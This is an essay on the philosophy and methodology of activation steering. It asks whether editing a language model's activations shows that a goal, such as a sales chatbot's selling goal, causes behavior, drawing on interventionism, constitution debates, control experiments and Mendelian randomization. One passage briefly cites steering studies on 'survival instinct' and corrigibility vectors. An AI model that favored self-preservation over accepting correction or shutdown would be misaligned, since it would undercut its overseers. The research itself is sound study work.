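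Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, show that a ban on mixed models is not enough without an exemption for the base. In any permitted model where an edit changes a mental state and thereby the outcome, one can replace the mental state with its base. The new model is also permitted, and in it the edit changes the outcome through the base. Together, the two models show that the edit reaches the outcome by two routes, although neither model contains both. Gebharter and Sekatskaya grant that Woodward's exemption would allow such an edit, but object, following a later paper by Baumgartner, that nobody could then tell which route produced the change in the outcome.

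Their own solution is to loosen supervenience, so that fixing the base may fix only the probabilities of different mental states, rather than the mental state itself as on the usual definition. In their example, a brain can be in one of four physical states, which go with a particular mental state 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the time. An intervention could then switch the mental state while the brain stayed in, say, the second physical state, which would make the strict test possible.

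The drawback is that if the switch changed some physical outcome, the outcome would depend on something besides its physical causes. This conflicts with the assumption that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Gebharter and Sekatskaya suggest that defenders of mental causation might give up this assumption or say that mental states cause only other mental states.

Neither option helps with goal edits. A language model computes the probability of each next word from its weights and activations alone. If these stay the same, no further fact about the model's goals could make "premium" more likely.

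### What the exemption does not cover

The exemption applies only to the states that make up the goal. Woodward says researchers should still hold fixed any variable that stands in an ordinary causal or correlational relation to the cause and the effect. The vector (2, 1, 1) raises the chatbot's cheerfulness whenever it raises the selling goal, but this regularity comes from the vector, not from what the goal is. So cheerfulness confounds the result if it affects the recommendations, even if no researcher knows how to build a vector that separates cheerfulness from the goal.

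Researchers also need to know which activations belong to the base, and Baetu objects that the exemption is legitimate only with independent evidence of what supervenes on what. A researcher who wrongly counts cheerfulness as part of the selling goal will treat a confounder as harmless, while one who wrongly leaves it out may remove it from the vector and then conclude from the weaker result that the goal matters little.

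The base may also include more than the activations. On many theories of mind, a state counts as a goal partly because of its role in the whole system. If so, the first two activations make up a selling goal only because the network's weights make later layers use them in certain ways across many conversations. Suppose someone alters the weights so that these activations no longer affect how the chatbot handles refunds and complaints. The chatbot may no longer have a general goal of selling, but its reply to the customer asking about opening hours could be exactly the same.

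Weslake thinks that cases like this are harder for Woodward's theory than the original exclusion argument. If the states that produce a behavior are only part of the base, we can hold them fixed and change the goal through the rest. The behavior then stays the same, so the goal has no effect on it in a model that contains those states. A defender can reply that a variable counts as a cause if it is one in at least one model, but Weslake argues that this reply exposes a weakness in the theory.

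Experiments could help to settle which states make up the goal. To find out whether cheerfulness is part of the selling goal, researchers could increase cheerfulness alone and see whether the goal gets stronger. They would need a measure of the goal that doesn't assume the answer. A measure built from the same sales prompts as the vector would assume it, because it would count the cheerfulness in those prompts as part of selling.

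## The constitutive view: levels that always move together show what a goal is made of

An experimenter who lets a goal's base change along with the goal has to know which activations belong to the base. Philosophers of biology and neuroscience face the same problem when they ask which parts of an animal or machine make up something it does. Several of them treat fat-handedness as a clue. If every way of changing a whole also changes certain parts, the whole may consist of those parts.

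### Craver's test

*Constitution* is the relation between a whole's activity and the activities of its parts that make up that activity. When something touches the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head, the worm backs up, and its backing up is made up of certain neurons firing, certain muscles contracting, and so on. The worm may also be digesting, but digestion is not part of backing up.

In the 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, called *mutual manipulability*, for whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind a whole's activity. Experimenters intervene on the part and see whether the whole's activity changes, then intervene on the whole and see whether the part's activity changes. The part belongs if both happen. ALML, one of the worm's touch neurons, would pass if silencing it stopped the worm from backing up and a tap on the head made the neuron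 fire. Increased blood flow in the brain accompanies many mental tasks, but it fails the test because preventing the increase does not stop someone from performing the task.

Craver took the definition of an intervention from Woodward, who designed it for detecting causes. But parts do not cause the wholes they compose. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) cites David Lewis's point that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause speaking its first half.

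Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that no part of a mimosa could pass the test. A whole and its parts do not cause one another, so a touch that makes the plant fold its leaves must affect the folding and the cells along separate paths. The touch therefore fails Woodward's 2003 conditions for an intervention, as does anything else that folds the leaves.

Woodward's revised conditions, which exempt the base, let the touch count as an intervention. But his revised definition of causation then makes the folding and the cells causes of each other. The philosopher Bert Leuridan accepts that constitution is a two-way kind of causation. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead add the requirement that X causes Y only if some intervention could change X before Y changes. The pressure in the mimosa's cells drops while the leaves fold, so neither counts as a cause of the other.

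### Wholes that nobody can change alone

Baumgartner and Gebharter concede that mutual manipulability alone is no evidence of constitution. The touch might have two separate effects, as low air pressure does in the barometer case. The folding and the cells would change together under either explanation.

The two explanations lead us to expect different results from further experiments. If the folding of the leaves and the changes in the cells are separate effects of a touch, somebody should eventually find a way to fold the leaves without changing the cells, just as anyone can push a barometer needle without changing the weather. If the folding consists in what the cells do, nobody will ever find such a way, so each failed attempt is indirect evidence of constitution. Baumgartner and Gebharter's *fat-handedness criterion* requires that every intervention on the whole also change at least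 one of the proposed parts. Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, also bases constitution on fat-handed interventions, but adds that every intervention on a part must change the whole.

Krickel (2018) objects to both accounts in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*. Romero's extra requirement excludes parts that can change while the whole stays the same, such as the sales chatbot's first two activations when they go from (4, 1.5) to (1.5, 4). Krickel's objection to Baumgartner and Gebharter imagines someone stopping a moving car with a huge hammer, which also breaks the windshield. Their criterion only requires each intervention to change *some* member of the proposed set, so it can't exclude the windshield from a set that contains the parts that move the car.

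Krickel also points out that nobody can try every intervention and the explanation by separate effects is always available. This raises the question of whether researchers have any good reason to look for a further relation called constitution.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, defend a later version that excludes the windshield. It requires the set of parts to be minimal, so that dropping any member would let some cause change the whole without changing any of the remaining parts. The windshield can be left out because whatever stops the car still changes something else in the set. They grant that the evidence remains inductive, which seems tolerable because the same is true of any claim that something never happens.

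### One change at each level

*Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, which Krickel later wrote with Baumgartner and Casini, proposes a way to learn about constitution from a single experiment. It describes an amplifier with two transistors and a loose heat sink. A hammer that smashes both the heat sink and a transistor changes the amplification, although the heat sink contributes nothing to it. The experiment is misleading because the hammer hits two things at the same level.

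They call an intervention on a part *horizontally surgical* if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes the part to change.
2. If it changes the whole too, both changes happen at the same time.
3. It directly changes at most one thing at each level below the whole.

If such an intervention changes the whole, the part it changed helps make up the whole. A whole can't change unless, at every lower level, something that makes it up changes at the same time. The intervention directly changed only one thing at the part's level, so the whole's change must have consisted in the change to that thing. The second condition excludes a properly working heat sink, because it warms up only as an effect of what the transistor does.

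This definition allows the unavoidable change across levels, from the chatbot's first activation to its selling goal, but forbids side effects within a level, such as a change in cheerfulness.

However, the clean vector (2, 1, 0) directly changes two activations. It fails the third condition if each activation counts as a separate thing, but passes if a position along one direction in activation space counts as one thing. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel assume that researchers already know what counts as a single behavior, and give no criterion for deciding. A real steering vector changes thousands of activations at once, so without a criterion nobody can tell whether it is horizontally surgical. Counting directions seems natural for networks, but a single direction may mix several features, as (2, 1, 1) did.

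### Which activations make up the selling goal

Craver, Krickel, Baumgartner and their coauthors discuss plants, amplifiers, worms and mice in these papers, not artificial neural networks, but their reasoning applies to the chatbot with little adjustment. Suppose researchers can measure its selling goal but don't know which of its three activations make up the goal. They start from the activations for the question about opening hours, (1, 0, 0), and try five edits.

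| Activations after the edit | Selling goal | Activations that changed |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1.5, 1.5) | 5.5 | All three |
| (4, 1.5, 0) | 5.5 | First and second |
| (5.5, 0, 0) | 5.5 | First |
| (1, 4.5, 0) | 5.5 | Second |
| (1, 0, 1.5) | 1 | Third |

The edit to (4, 1.5, 1.5), made with the original sales vector, changes all three activations, so each remains a candidate for the goal's base. The edit to (5.5, 0, 0) is horizontally surgical, changing only the first activation, and it strengthens the goal, so the first activation must be part of the base. The edit to (1, 4.5, 0) shows the same for the second. Every edit that changed the goal changed at least one of these two activations, which is not true of either one alone, so the base needs both but does not need the third, cheerfulness.

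The researchers learned this only because some edits left parts of the layer unchanged. Rewording the prompt or steering at an earlier layer usually shifts nearly every activation in a later layer at least slightly, so if researchers used only methods like these, nearly all of them would seem to move with the goal.

In a real network, nobody can calculate the goal as a simple sum, and a measure built from the activations may already assume which activations make up the goal. Researchers might instead infer the goal from the model's behavior over many conversations, but activations that only carry the goal's influence toward the output would also affect this measure. Because the behavior comes after both kinds of activation, researchers can't use simultaneity to tell them apart.

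Even a perfect measure wouldn't show whether the goal causes anything. Suppose the chatbot's later layers didn't use the first two activations, and the chatbot recommended the premium plan whenever the third was high. The table would stay the same. People might then doubt that the sum should be called a selling goal, but their doubt would come from the recommendations, which aren't in the table.

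### From the question to the reply

Researchers have to follow a part's influence over time to find out what it does, and two revisions of Craver's test use this approach. Krickel divides the whole's activity into stages. A part counts as a component if an earlier stage causes its activity and its activity causes a later stage. In Krickel's example, a mouse searches a pool for a hidden platform. Putting the mouse in at a different place plausibly changes what its hippocampus, a brain region that maps its surroundings, does a little later. Changing that activity then plausibly changes when the mouse finds the platform. The stages and the brain activity happen at different times, so they can cause one another without anything causing itself.

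Craver and colleagues describe the whole as a process that leads from an input to an output. For the worm, the input is the touch and the output is the movement backward. Their criterion, *matched interlevel experiments*, combines three results about a part such as the ALML neuron:

- When experimenters touch the worm's head but silence the neuron, the worm's response changes or disappears.
- When they stimulate the neuron directly, the worm backs up.
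- When they touch the head and the worm backs up, they detect the neuron firing.

The firing that experimenters produce or prevent must also overlap, in kind and amount, with the firing they record after a touch. Suppose a touch makes the neuron fire in rhythmic bursts. If the worm turns when experimenters drive the neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second, that shows little about what the touch does.

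These results show that the neuron lies causally between the touch and the movement, and Craver and colleagues hold that constitution is this "causal betweenness". Each experiment tests for causation between separate events, which avoids the difficulty about parts causing wholes. Craver and colleagues also agree with the permissive view that a whole and its parts are not rival causes, so they deny that fat-handedness was the real problem.

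This recipe suits steering experiments. Researchers would suppress the chatbot's first activation during a sales conversation, raise it during a neutral one, record it in ordinary sales conversations, and compare its values. The matching condition helps check steering strength. The clean vector pushed the first activation to 4, but it averaged 3 on prompts that call for a sales pitch, so the researchers should find out whether it ever reaches 4 in ordinary conversations.

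Baumgartner and Casini reject the new criterion because they think it turns constitution into ordinary causation and can show that something is a part but never that it isn't. A kidney regulates the concentration of the blood, but removing one has no effect if the other compensates. Craver and colleagues use this example to explain why their criterion is only a sufficient condition. Baumgartner and Casini reply that Craver's original aim was to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, which requires a way to rule out non-parts. Their own theory counts both kidneys as parts.

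Baumgartner and Casini also construct a case in which a part passes all the experiments but never carries any influence from input to output. The part responds to the input only under one background condition, and the output responds to the part only under two others. Each experiment succeeds if researchers run it under a suitable condition. Steering researchers risk the same mistake when they record activations in one kind of conversation and edit them in another. Baumgartner and Casini suggest keeping the background fixed, blocking the other routes, and checking whether changing the input still changes the output.

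Şerban (2026) similarly argues in *Rethinking interlevel experiments* that the new framework reduces constitution to causal mediation. That complaint should not trouble someone who wants to know what drives a chatbot's recommendations, but the reduction does affect what a goal edit can show. The matched experiments could establish that the first activation carries influence from the customer's question to the reply without including the selling goal as a variable. Researchers would still need the evidence in the table to connect that activation to the goal.

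## The comparative view: controls can make an imprecise edit informative

The strict and permissive views disagree about which extra changes spoil an edit. Laboratory interventions are rarely clean either, and scientists mostly deal with the extra changes by running a control experiment. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a virus damages cells. She has to pipette the virus into a dish and gently shake it, which might also damage the cells. So she pipettes harmless liquid into a second dish of cells and shakes it the same way. If only the cells in the first dish are damaged, the virus is the likely cause, even though adding it also disturbed the cells.

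Baetu, who uses an example like this, thinks that such controls answer Baumgartner's challenge better than Woodward's exemption for the base does.

### Comparable runs

Under Woodward's 2003 definition, experimenters hold other variables fixed while they change one. Baetu points out that few experiments in biology work that way. Holding everything fixed suits a comparison of one patient before and after a treatment, but that comparison works only if the illness is stable, since people get over the flu with or without a drug. Most experiments instead run a test group and a control group side by side. The groups must start out alike and face the same outside influences, but anything in them may change during the experiment if it would change equally in both. The experimenters don't need to know what other factors affect the outcome, or whether any of those factors is the base of something else.

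Neural networks meet this requirement better than patients do, because a researcher can run the same network on the same prompt with and without an edit. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that a network contains no extra randomness, so a given input and edit always produce the same activations and output. Any difference between the two runs therefore comes from the edit.

A difference between comparable groups may still not come from the goal. Baetu separately requires that an intervention be accurate, and making the groups comparable doesn't ensure that. Woodward met this requirement by ruling that what makes up a thing cannot confound it, and his main example was total cholesterol. Baetu objects that we learn nothing about the body from a definition of total cholesterol. The claim that all the cholesterol in the blood is in either the high-density or the low-density form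 is about the body, but it is a hypothesis that tests could refute. Woodward seems to me to be right about the arithmetic, but Baetu's objection applies to goals in real networks, because stipulating that certain activations make up a goal doesn't show that they do.

Finding out what an imprecise intervention changed then takes more experiments. Baetu discusses a 1997 study in which hypnotic suggestion changed how unpleasant people found painful heat, but not how intense it felt. The suggestion also changed activity in one brain region, the anterior cingulate cortex. The change in unpleasantness may have caused the change in brain activity, or the suggestion may have changed the brain activity first, which then changed the ratings. According to Baetu, the researchers made no claim about which variable the suggestion targeted. The same caution applies to a steering vector made from sales prompts,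 because "selling" is a guess about what the vector changes.

### Soft interventions

Steering is also a soft intervention, but this is a smaller problem. Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, compare soft interventions with hard ones, which cut a variable off from its other causes. They cite the philosopher John Campbell's argument that nobody can perform a hard intervention on a mental state, because a belief unrelated to a person's earlier beliefs and experiences might no longer belong to the same person.

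Soft interventions are more informative in some ways. When no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, a single experiment with soft interventions on many variables at once can reveal all the causal relations among the measured variables. Hard interventions can take up to log₂(N) + 1 experiments for N variables, or four for eight variables. But soft interventions need more data and don't remove confounding. Even when a researcher steers the chatbot, an eager customer still strengthens its selling goal and still gets more recommendations for other reasons. The researcher should therefore compare steered and unsteered replies to the same customers, rather than just check whether a stronger selling goal goes with more recommendations across customers.

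These results assume that each intervention acts directly on only one variable. Eberhardt and Scheines say in a footnote that the results do not hold in general for fat-handed interventions, so the side effects still have to be dealt with.

### How much a control can tell

We can write the result of an edit as a sum:

Δ = g·b + s

Here Δ is the difference in behavior between the edited and unedited runs, g is how far the edit moves the goal, b is how much behavior changes per unit of change in the goal, and s is what the side effects contribute. Since no edit can separate a goal from its base, b includes the effects of both.

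Suppose an edit strengthens the chatbot's selling goal by one unit (g = 1) and makes the chatbot 30 percentage points more likely to recommend the premium plan (Δ = 0.30). If the goal caused the whole increase, b is 0.30 and s is 0. If cheerfulness caused it, b is 0 and s is 0.30. The result fits both explanations equally well.

Now suppose the researcher makes a second edit that raises cheerfulness by the same amount but doesn't change the goal. For this edit g = 0, so the whole change in behavior is s. If this control and others like it show that s is between −0.05 and 0.05, b must be between 0.25 and 0.35. We have then learned roughly how much the goal matters, even though the original edit is still fat-handed.

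This bound depends on knowing g. If the edit moved the goal by between half a unit and one unit, b could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.70. The formula also assumes that the two contributions add up. If cheerfulness leads to recommendations only when the selling goal is strong, raising cheerfulness alone will not change recommendations, and the researcher will wrongly attribute the edit's whole effect to the goal.

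A control can change how strongly a result supports one explanation over another, even when nobody can put a bound on s. As an example with invented numbers, suppose we start with a 50% probability that the goal is a cause and a 50% probability that only side effects act. The edit would increase recommendations with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. If recommendations do increase, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, and the probability that the goal is a cause rises from 50% to 67%.

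Then we add a control that reproduces the side effects without the goal, and look for a result in which the edit works and the control doesn't. Side effects alone would rarely produce this, so the probability of the result when the goal isn't a cause might fall from 0.4 to 0.05. If the probability when the goal is a cause stays at 0.8, the likelihood ratio rises to 16, and the probability that the goal is a cause rises to 94%.

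### Which rival each control excludes

A *sham edit* repeats the procedure but leaves out the part that is supposed to matter. Baetu mentions a study in which people watched live scans of their own brains and learned to control activity in a region involved in pain, and their pain then increased or decreased. Other people trained with scans of a different region or of someone else's brain, and their pain didn't change in this way. This made it unlikely that the training routine alone caused the change.

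The simplest sham for a network overwrites some activations with identical values, which should change nothing. It can reveal bugs in the code but not much else. A more useful sham builds the steering vector from scrambled labels, using a coin flip to decide which prompt in each pair counts as the sales prompt. If the scrambled vector works as well as the real one, the effect has little to do with the contrast between selling and not selling.

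Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tried this on seven behaviors in four small language models. The behaviors included survival instinct, meaning a preference for answers that keep the AI running, and corrigibility, meaning a preference for answers that accept correction or shutdown. The scrambled vectors had almost no effect on average, but this average is a poor guide because a coin flip is as likely to produce a vector that points backward as one that points forward, and their effects cancel out. Comparing the real vector with individual scrambled vectors is more informative. The real vector beat nearly all of its 20 scrambled vectors in 79 of 109 settings.

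Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) explain in *SteerCheck* why it can be so hard for a steering vector to outperform scrambled versions of itself. If every pair of prompts differed in exactly the same way, scrambling the pairs and rescaling the result would give back either the original vector or its reverse. Real pairs differ in partly the same way, so a scrambled vector can keep part of the original direction. In one test on Qwen3-14B, an open model, a quarter of 320 scrambled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Four of them had a larger effect than the original, all with similarities above 0.8.

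*Random directions of equal size* show whether any push of that strength would have had the same effect. In several conditions of *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026), the chosen vector did not clearly stand out from 20 random ones. Researchers need more than one random direction, because a single one can happen to affect the behavior, as it did in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026). Vectors of equal length can also disturb a network by different amounts, since it may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. So Raj and Luo and colleagues also rescale random vectors so that the vectors change the network's word predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the steering vector does.

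Even with these precautions, comparing a vector with random directions is a weak test of a claim about a goal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature, so it barely changes the selling goal or the cheerfulness. If cheerful chatbots recommend the premium plan more often, a vector that adds only cheerfulness will also easily outperform random directions.

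A *dose-response* test varies the strength and sign of an edit. It is good at exposing general damage, which should push behavior the same way whether we add or subtract the vector. Raj had another AI model grade free-form answers from 0 to 4. Average sycophancy moved in the intended directions, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with the vector subtracted and 2.77 with it added. Average hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted. That looks more like damage than control over hallucination, even though the same vectors had worked on multiple-choice questions.

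But a dose-response test can't separate the goal from side effects that grow along with it, as cheerfulness does with the sales vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) describes a related problem. Some directions have almost no effect on later layers, so adding one to a steering vector gives a different vector with nearly the same effect. In the paper's experiments, adding random perpendicular vectors barely changed the scores for traits such as politeness at any strength tested. The paper also reports two sentiment vectors that pointed in roughly opposite directions and gave similar scores, though this may be because neither vector did much.

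*Same-goal replacement* patches in activations from another conversation where the goal is just as strong but other things differ, as researchers did with the location of the cheese in a maze-solving network. If the behavior stays the same, neither patching itself nor anything that differed between the conversations is responsible for the original result. The choice of conversation matters because the test can't rule out a trait, such as cheerfulness, that is equally strong in both.

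### Several imperfect edits

Researchers can also use several edits that all strengthen the goal but have different side effects. Each edit's side effects could still explain its own result, but if the results agree, no single side effect explains them all. Geneticists have worked out this kind of reasoning in detail.

Geneticists can test whether cholesterol causes heart disease by comparing people who inherited a gene variant that raises cholesterol with people who didn't. *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025) compares this method, *Mendelian randomization*, to a clinical trial because chance decides which of a parent's variants a child inherits. The variant serves as an *instrument*, something outside the system that shifts the suspected cause. Eberhardt and Scheines point out that soft interventions closely resemble instruments.

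*Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations* (Burgess, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists three conditions for an instrument. It must be associated with the suspected cause, it must not be linked to the outcome through a confounder, and it must not affect the outcome except through the suspected cause. Many genetic variants fail the last condition because they have several effects, which geneticists call *pleiotropy*. In *horizontal* pleiotropy, the variant also affects the outcome along a separate path, like a side effect of a goal edit. In *vertical* pleiotropy, the other variable it affects lies on the same path as the suspected cause, like a consequence of the goal's change, so the condition still holds.

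Burgess and colleagues suggest a way to tell horizontal from vertical pleiotropy. If only a few of the variants that raise cholesterol also change some other variable, the pleiotropy is probably horizontal, but if all of them do, it is more likely vertical. By the same reasoning, if ten vectors strengthen the selling goal and only one makes the chatbot more cheerful, cheerfulness is probably a side effect of that one vector.

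Dividing Δ by g gives an estimate of b for each edit, with an error of s/g. Geneticists have several ways to combine such estimates, and each depends on a different assumption about side effects. Suppose five vectors give estimates of 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.50. Their mean is 0.31, which is a good estimate if the side effects cancel out on average. Their median is 0.20, which is a good estimate if most of the vectors have no side effects that matter. The most common value is also 0.20, which is a good estimate even if the vectors without such side effects are a minority, as long as they form the largest group with the same estimate.

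The *MR-Egger* method can work even if every instrument has side effects. It plots Δ against g and fits a straight line that need not pass through zero. The line's height at g = 0 estimates the average side effect, as *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments* explains, and the slope estimates b. The method assumes that the size of an instrument's side effects is unrelated to how strongly it moves the suspected cause. *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments* warns that the estimate can be wrong otherwise. The table shows why, using three edits and a true b of 0.2.

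| Change in the goal (g) | Δ if side effects always add 0.1 | Δ if side effects add 0.1 for each unit of g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

In the middle column, the line has a slope of 0.2 and a height of 0.1 at g = 0, and both are correct. In the right-hand column, the line goes through zero with a slope of 0.3, so the method misses the side effects and overstates the goal's influence by half. A researcher who uses one vector at three strengths will get the result in the right-hand column, because the side effects grow with the dose.

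Using different vectors may not be enough either. Burgess and colleagues warn that variants from the same gene region tend to be either all valid or all invalid, which makes methods such as the median less reliable. Vectors made from the same sales prompts would probably also fail together, since the prompts are all cheerful. The researcher would do better to vary the prompts, the layer and the method of building the vector. Even then, if sales talk is cheerful in nearly all the text the model learned from, almost any vector for selling may add cheerfulness. *Recent Developments in Mendelian Randomization Studies* recommends more confidence in a result when methods with different assumptions agree, but that agreement is weaker evidence when the same problem affects every instrument.

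Nobody seems to have applied these methods to steering vectors yet. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to adopt the econometric practice of stating the assumptions behind a causal claim and testing at least one of them, though they explicitly do not propose importing instrumental variables. They found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of ten interpretability papers, or in a further check of 30 based on titles and abstracts.

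One obstacle is that a researcher who steers a chatbot needs a measure of its selling goal that doesn't depend on the recommendations the goal is supposed to explain. For comparison, a blood test measures cholesterol without reference to heart disease. Another obstacle is that estimates can differ even when the edits have no side effects. Genetic variants that raise body weight by different biological routes may have different effects on disease. Similarly, two clean edits to the selling goal can have different effects if the network gives more weight to one part of the goal's base than to another.

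### Rivals nobody has thought of

A defender of the strict view can accept all these controls but object that each excludes only a rival explanation that someone has thought of. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a good example. They built vectors to push four models toward a judgment, such as that a behavior is expected rather than taboo in a given setting. The models answered by choosing A, B or C, and "expected" was always C when the vectors were built. The vectors worked, even after the average effect of random vectors of the same length was subtracted.

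Gao and colleagues then assigned the letters differently. In all five new arrangements, the vectors pushed the models toward the old letter more strongly than toward the intended judgment, and in two they pushed the models away from the intended judgment. With X, Y and Z as the options, the vectors pushed the models toward Z. On a different set of moral questions, the vectors mostly pushed the models toward the intended judgment, whatever its letter. Neither random directions nor a dose-response test could have revealed this dependence on the letters.

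Luo and colleagues revealed a different rival explanation by changing what the user said. Their vectors were supposed to make models stick to the truth when a user was wrong, and they did so in both models tested, under both scoring methods. But when the user was right, the steered models gave less support to the correct answer in three of the four combinations of model and scoring method. Those vectors may have been making the models contradict people.

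Random assignment in a drug trial tends to balance even unknown differences between patients, but it can't separate a drug's intended effect from its side effects, because both come from taking the drug. Similarly, comparable runs let Baetu ignore unknown background causes, but not unknown side effects of the edit.

This weakens the evidence without making it worthless. In the invented example, a good control raised the likelihood ratio to 16. Suppose that, if only side effects act, there is a 10% chance that the control doesn't cover the responsible one, and that in that case the successful result has probability 0.8. Side effects alone would then produce that result with probability 0.125 instead of 0.05. The likelihood ratio falls to 6.4, and the probability that the goal is a cause falls from 94% to 86%.

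The 10% is the hardest number to justify. It has to be estimated from experience, such as how often later experiments have found side effects that earlier controls missed. For steering tests that rely on multiple-choice answers, I would put it well above 10%.

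## How far the side effects of steering spread, and whether better edits shrink them

A side effect that no control covers can still explain a result. The more side effects a typical edit has, the more this should worry researchers. Most researchers look for side effects after steering, using a handful of hand-picked measures. Ong and colleagues did this more systematically by steering many behaviors one at a time and measuring all the others each time.

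### Every behavior against every other

The 67 behaviors include asking clarifying questions, using analogies, showing empathy, and "initiative", which means offering suggestions the user didn't ask for. Ong and colleagues used three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and built a difference-of-means vector for each behavior from about 50 pairs of prompts. With each vector, they ran 96 prompts four times at each of five strengths, from negative to positive, within the range where the model still wrote normal text. The prompts included vague requests, broken code and complaints from angry customers. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored the roughly 128,000 replies from each model on all 67 behaviors, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

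Each pair of behaviors then gets one number. For example, if the average empathy score falls steadily from 2.0 to 1.7 as the concision vector goes from lowest to highest strength, the effect of concision on empathy is −0.3. An effect counts as significant only if it is consistent across prompts after correcting for the thousands of comparisons.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, depending on the model, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest was just over one point. Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

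These numbers depend on the AI judge. A second judge from a different company ranked replies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the two rankings met the team's own standard for agreement on only four. The count of side effects is probably more reliable than their measured sizes.

### Elaborate or terse

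The effects for each model form a matrix with a row for every steered behavior and a column for every measured one. The strongest pattern in this matrix explains about 64% of the variance. It would explain all of it if the vectors had the same side effects, differing only in strength and sign. In this pattern, some vectors make replies more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and background explanation, and others make them terse.

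Length doesn't fully explain the pattern, as it accounts for at most 19% of the variance. The pattern also doesn't come from overlap among the descriptions the judge works from, since the strongest pattern in the judge's scores explains only 9% to 10% of the variance in replies written without steering. Roughly half of the significant effects stay largely the same after the researchers remove the main pattern, so steering also has many specific side effects.

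A vector built from sales prompts may well make the chatbot's replies more elaborate, and a chatbot that volunteers more suggestions will mention the premium plan more often, whatever its goals are. Researchers could test for this by steering with a second vector that makes replies more elaborate without any selling.

The size of a side effect depends much more on which behavior the researchers measured (34% to 49% of the variation) than on which one they steered (5% to 15%). Of the nine strongest side effects that Ong and colleagues list for Gemma-3-4B, six were changes in initiative or in how readily the model gave examples. If nearly any vector shifts an outcome, a shift after a goal edit is weak evidence about the goal. Researchers could check for this beforehand by measuring how much the chatbot's recommendations change under vectors for a dozen unrelated behaviors.

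### Effects that run in opposite directions

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two steering vectors align, can't fully predict the side effects of steering with them. It gives one number for a pair of vectors, but the pair has two effects, A's on B and B's on A. Where both effects were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the 182 such pairs that Ong and colleagues could retest more strictly, 174 held up.

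For example, suppose a layer has two activations, the thoroughness vector is (1, 0), and the uncertainty vector is (1, 1). Suppose also that later layers make the reply more thorough in proportion to the first activation minus twice the second, and more openly uncertain in proportion to the sum of the two.

| Vector added | Change in thoroughness | Change in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
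| Uncertainty (1, 1) | −1 | +2 |

Both vectors have their intended effects, and their cosine similarity is 0.71, but one of the cross-effects is positive and the other negative. We can't determine these signs from the vectors alone, because they depend on how later layers use the activations. In the real models, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in the side effects. The best of several refinements explained 23%, and the best refinement differed between models.

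Ong and colleagues therefore tried to forecast side effects by estimating what later layers do. They fitted a linear map on ordinary replies to predict a later layer's activations from those at the steered layer. For each behavior, they also fitted a linear probe that estimates the judge's score from the later layer's activations. To forecast the effect of A on B without steering, they passed A's vector through the map and applied B's probe to the result.

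In the 10% of cases where the forecast predicted the largest effects, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. In the appendix, cosine similarity gets the direction right in 66% to 75% of the cases it flags, and the difference between the two methods is within the noise. The forecast is better at ranking a vector's side effects from most negative to most positive. Even so, the cases it flagged included only about a fifth of the largest side effects. A researcher could use the forecast to decide which side effects to check first, but not to conclude that a vector has none.

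### What a random direction rules out

The usual control for a steering vector is a random direction. Ong and colleagues tried a few at 7.5 times the normal strength, and the judge's scores moved by about 0.007 points. The median significant side effect of a real vector was about 30 times as large. The random test covered only six combinations and one random seed, but a random direction nearly always has little overlap with any particular feature, so we would expect this result.

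Subtracting the effect of a random direction removes almost nothing, so the side effects of the real vector stay in the result. Stricter random controls have the same weakness. In Raj's tests, the real vectors shifted behavior in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while random vectors stayed near zero even after rescaling. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain the effect, but a specific side effect of the real vector still could.

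Random directions are still a good test for general disturbance, because comparing an edit with one will usually show when the edit only makes the model slightly worse at everything. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports that, at all five strengths tested, a random vector of matched strength shifted a small model's next-word probabilities more than half as much as the real steering vector did. The real vector also lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 42.3% to 40.0%, which may be noise, and the random vector had a comparable effect.

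A meaningful vector with a different target is a better control for specific side effects than a random direction. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) builds one vector for each of two rival ethical frameworks and checks whether each raises its own framework's score more than the other vector does. The two vectors were interchangeable. A random-direction control could not have revealed this, because both vectors could easily outperform random ones.

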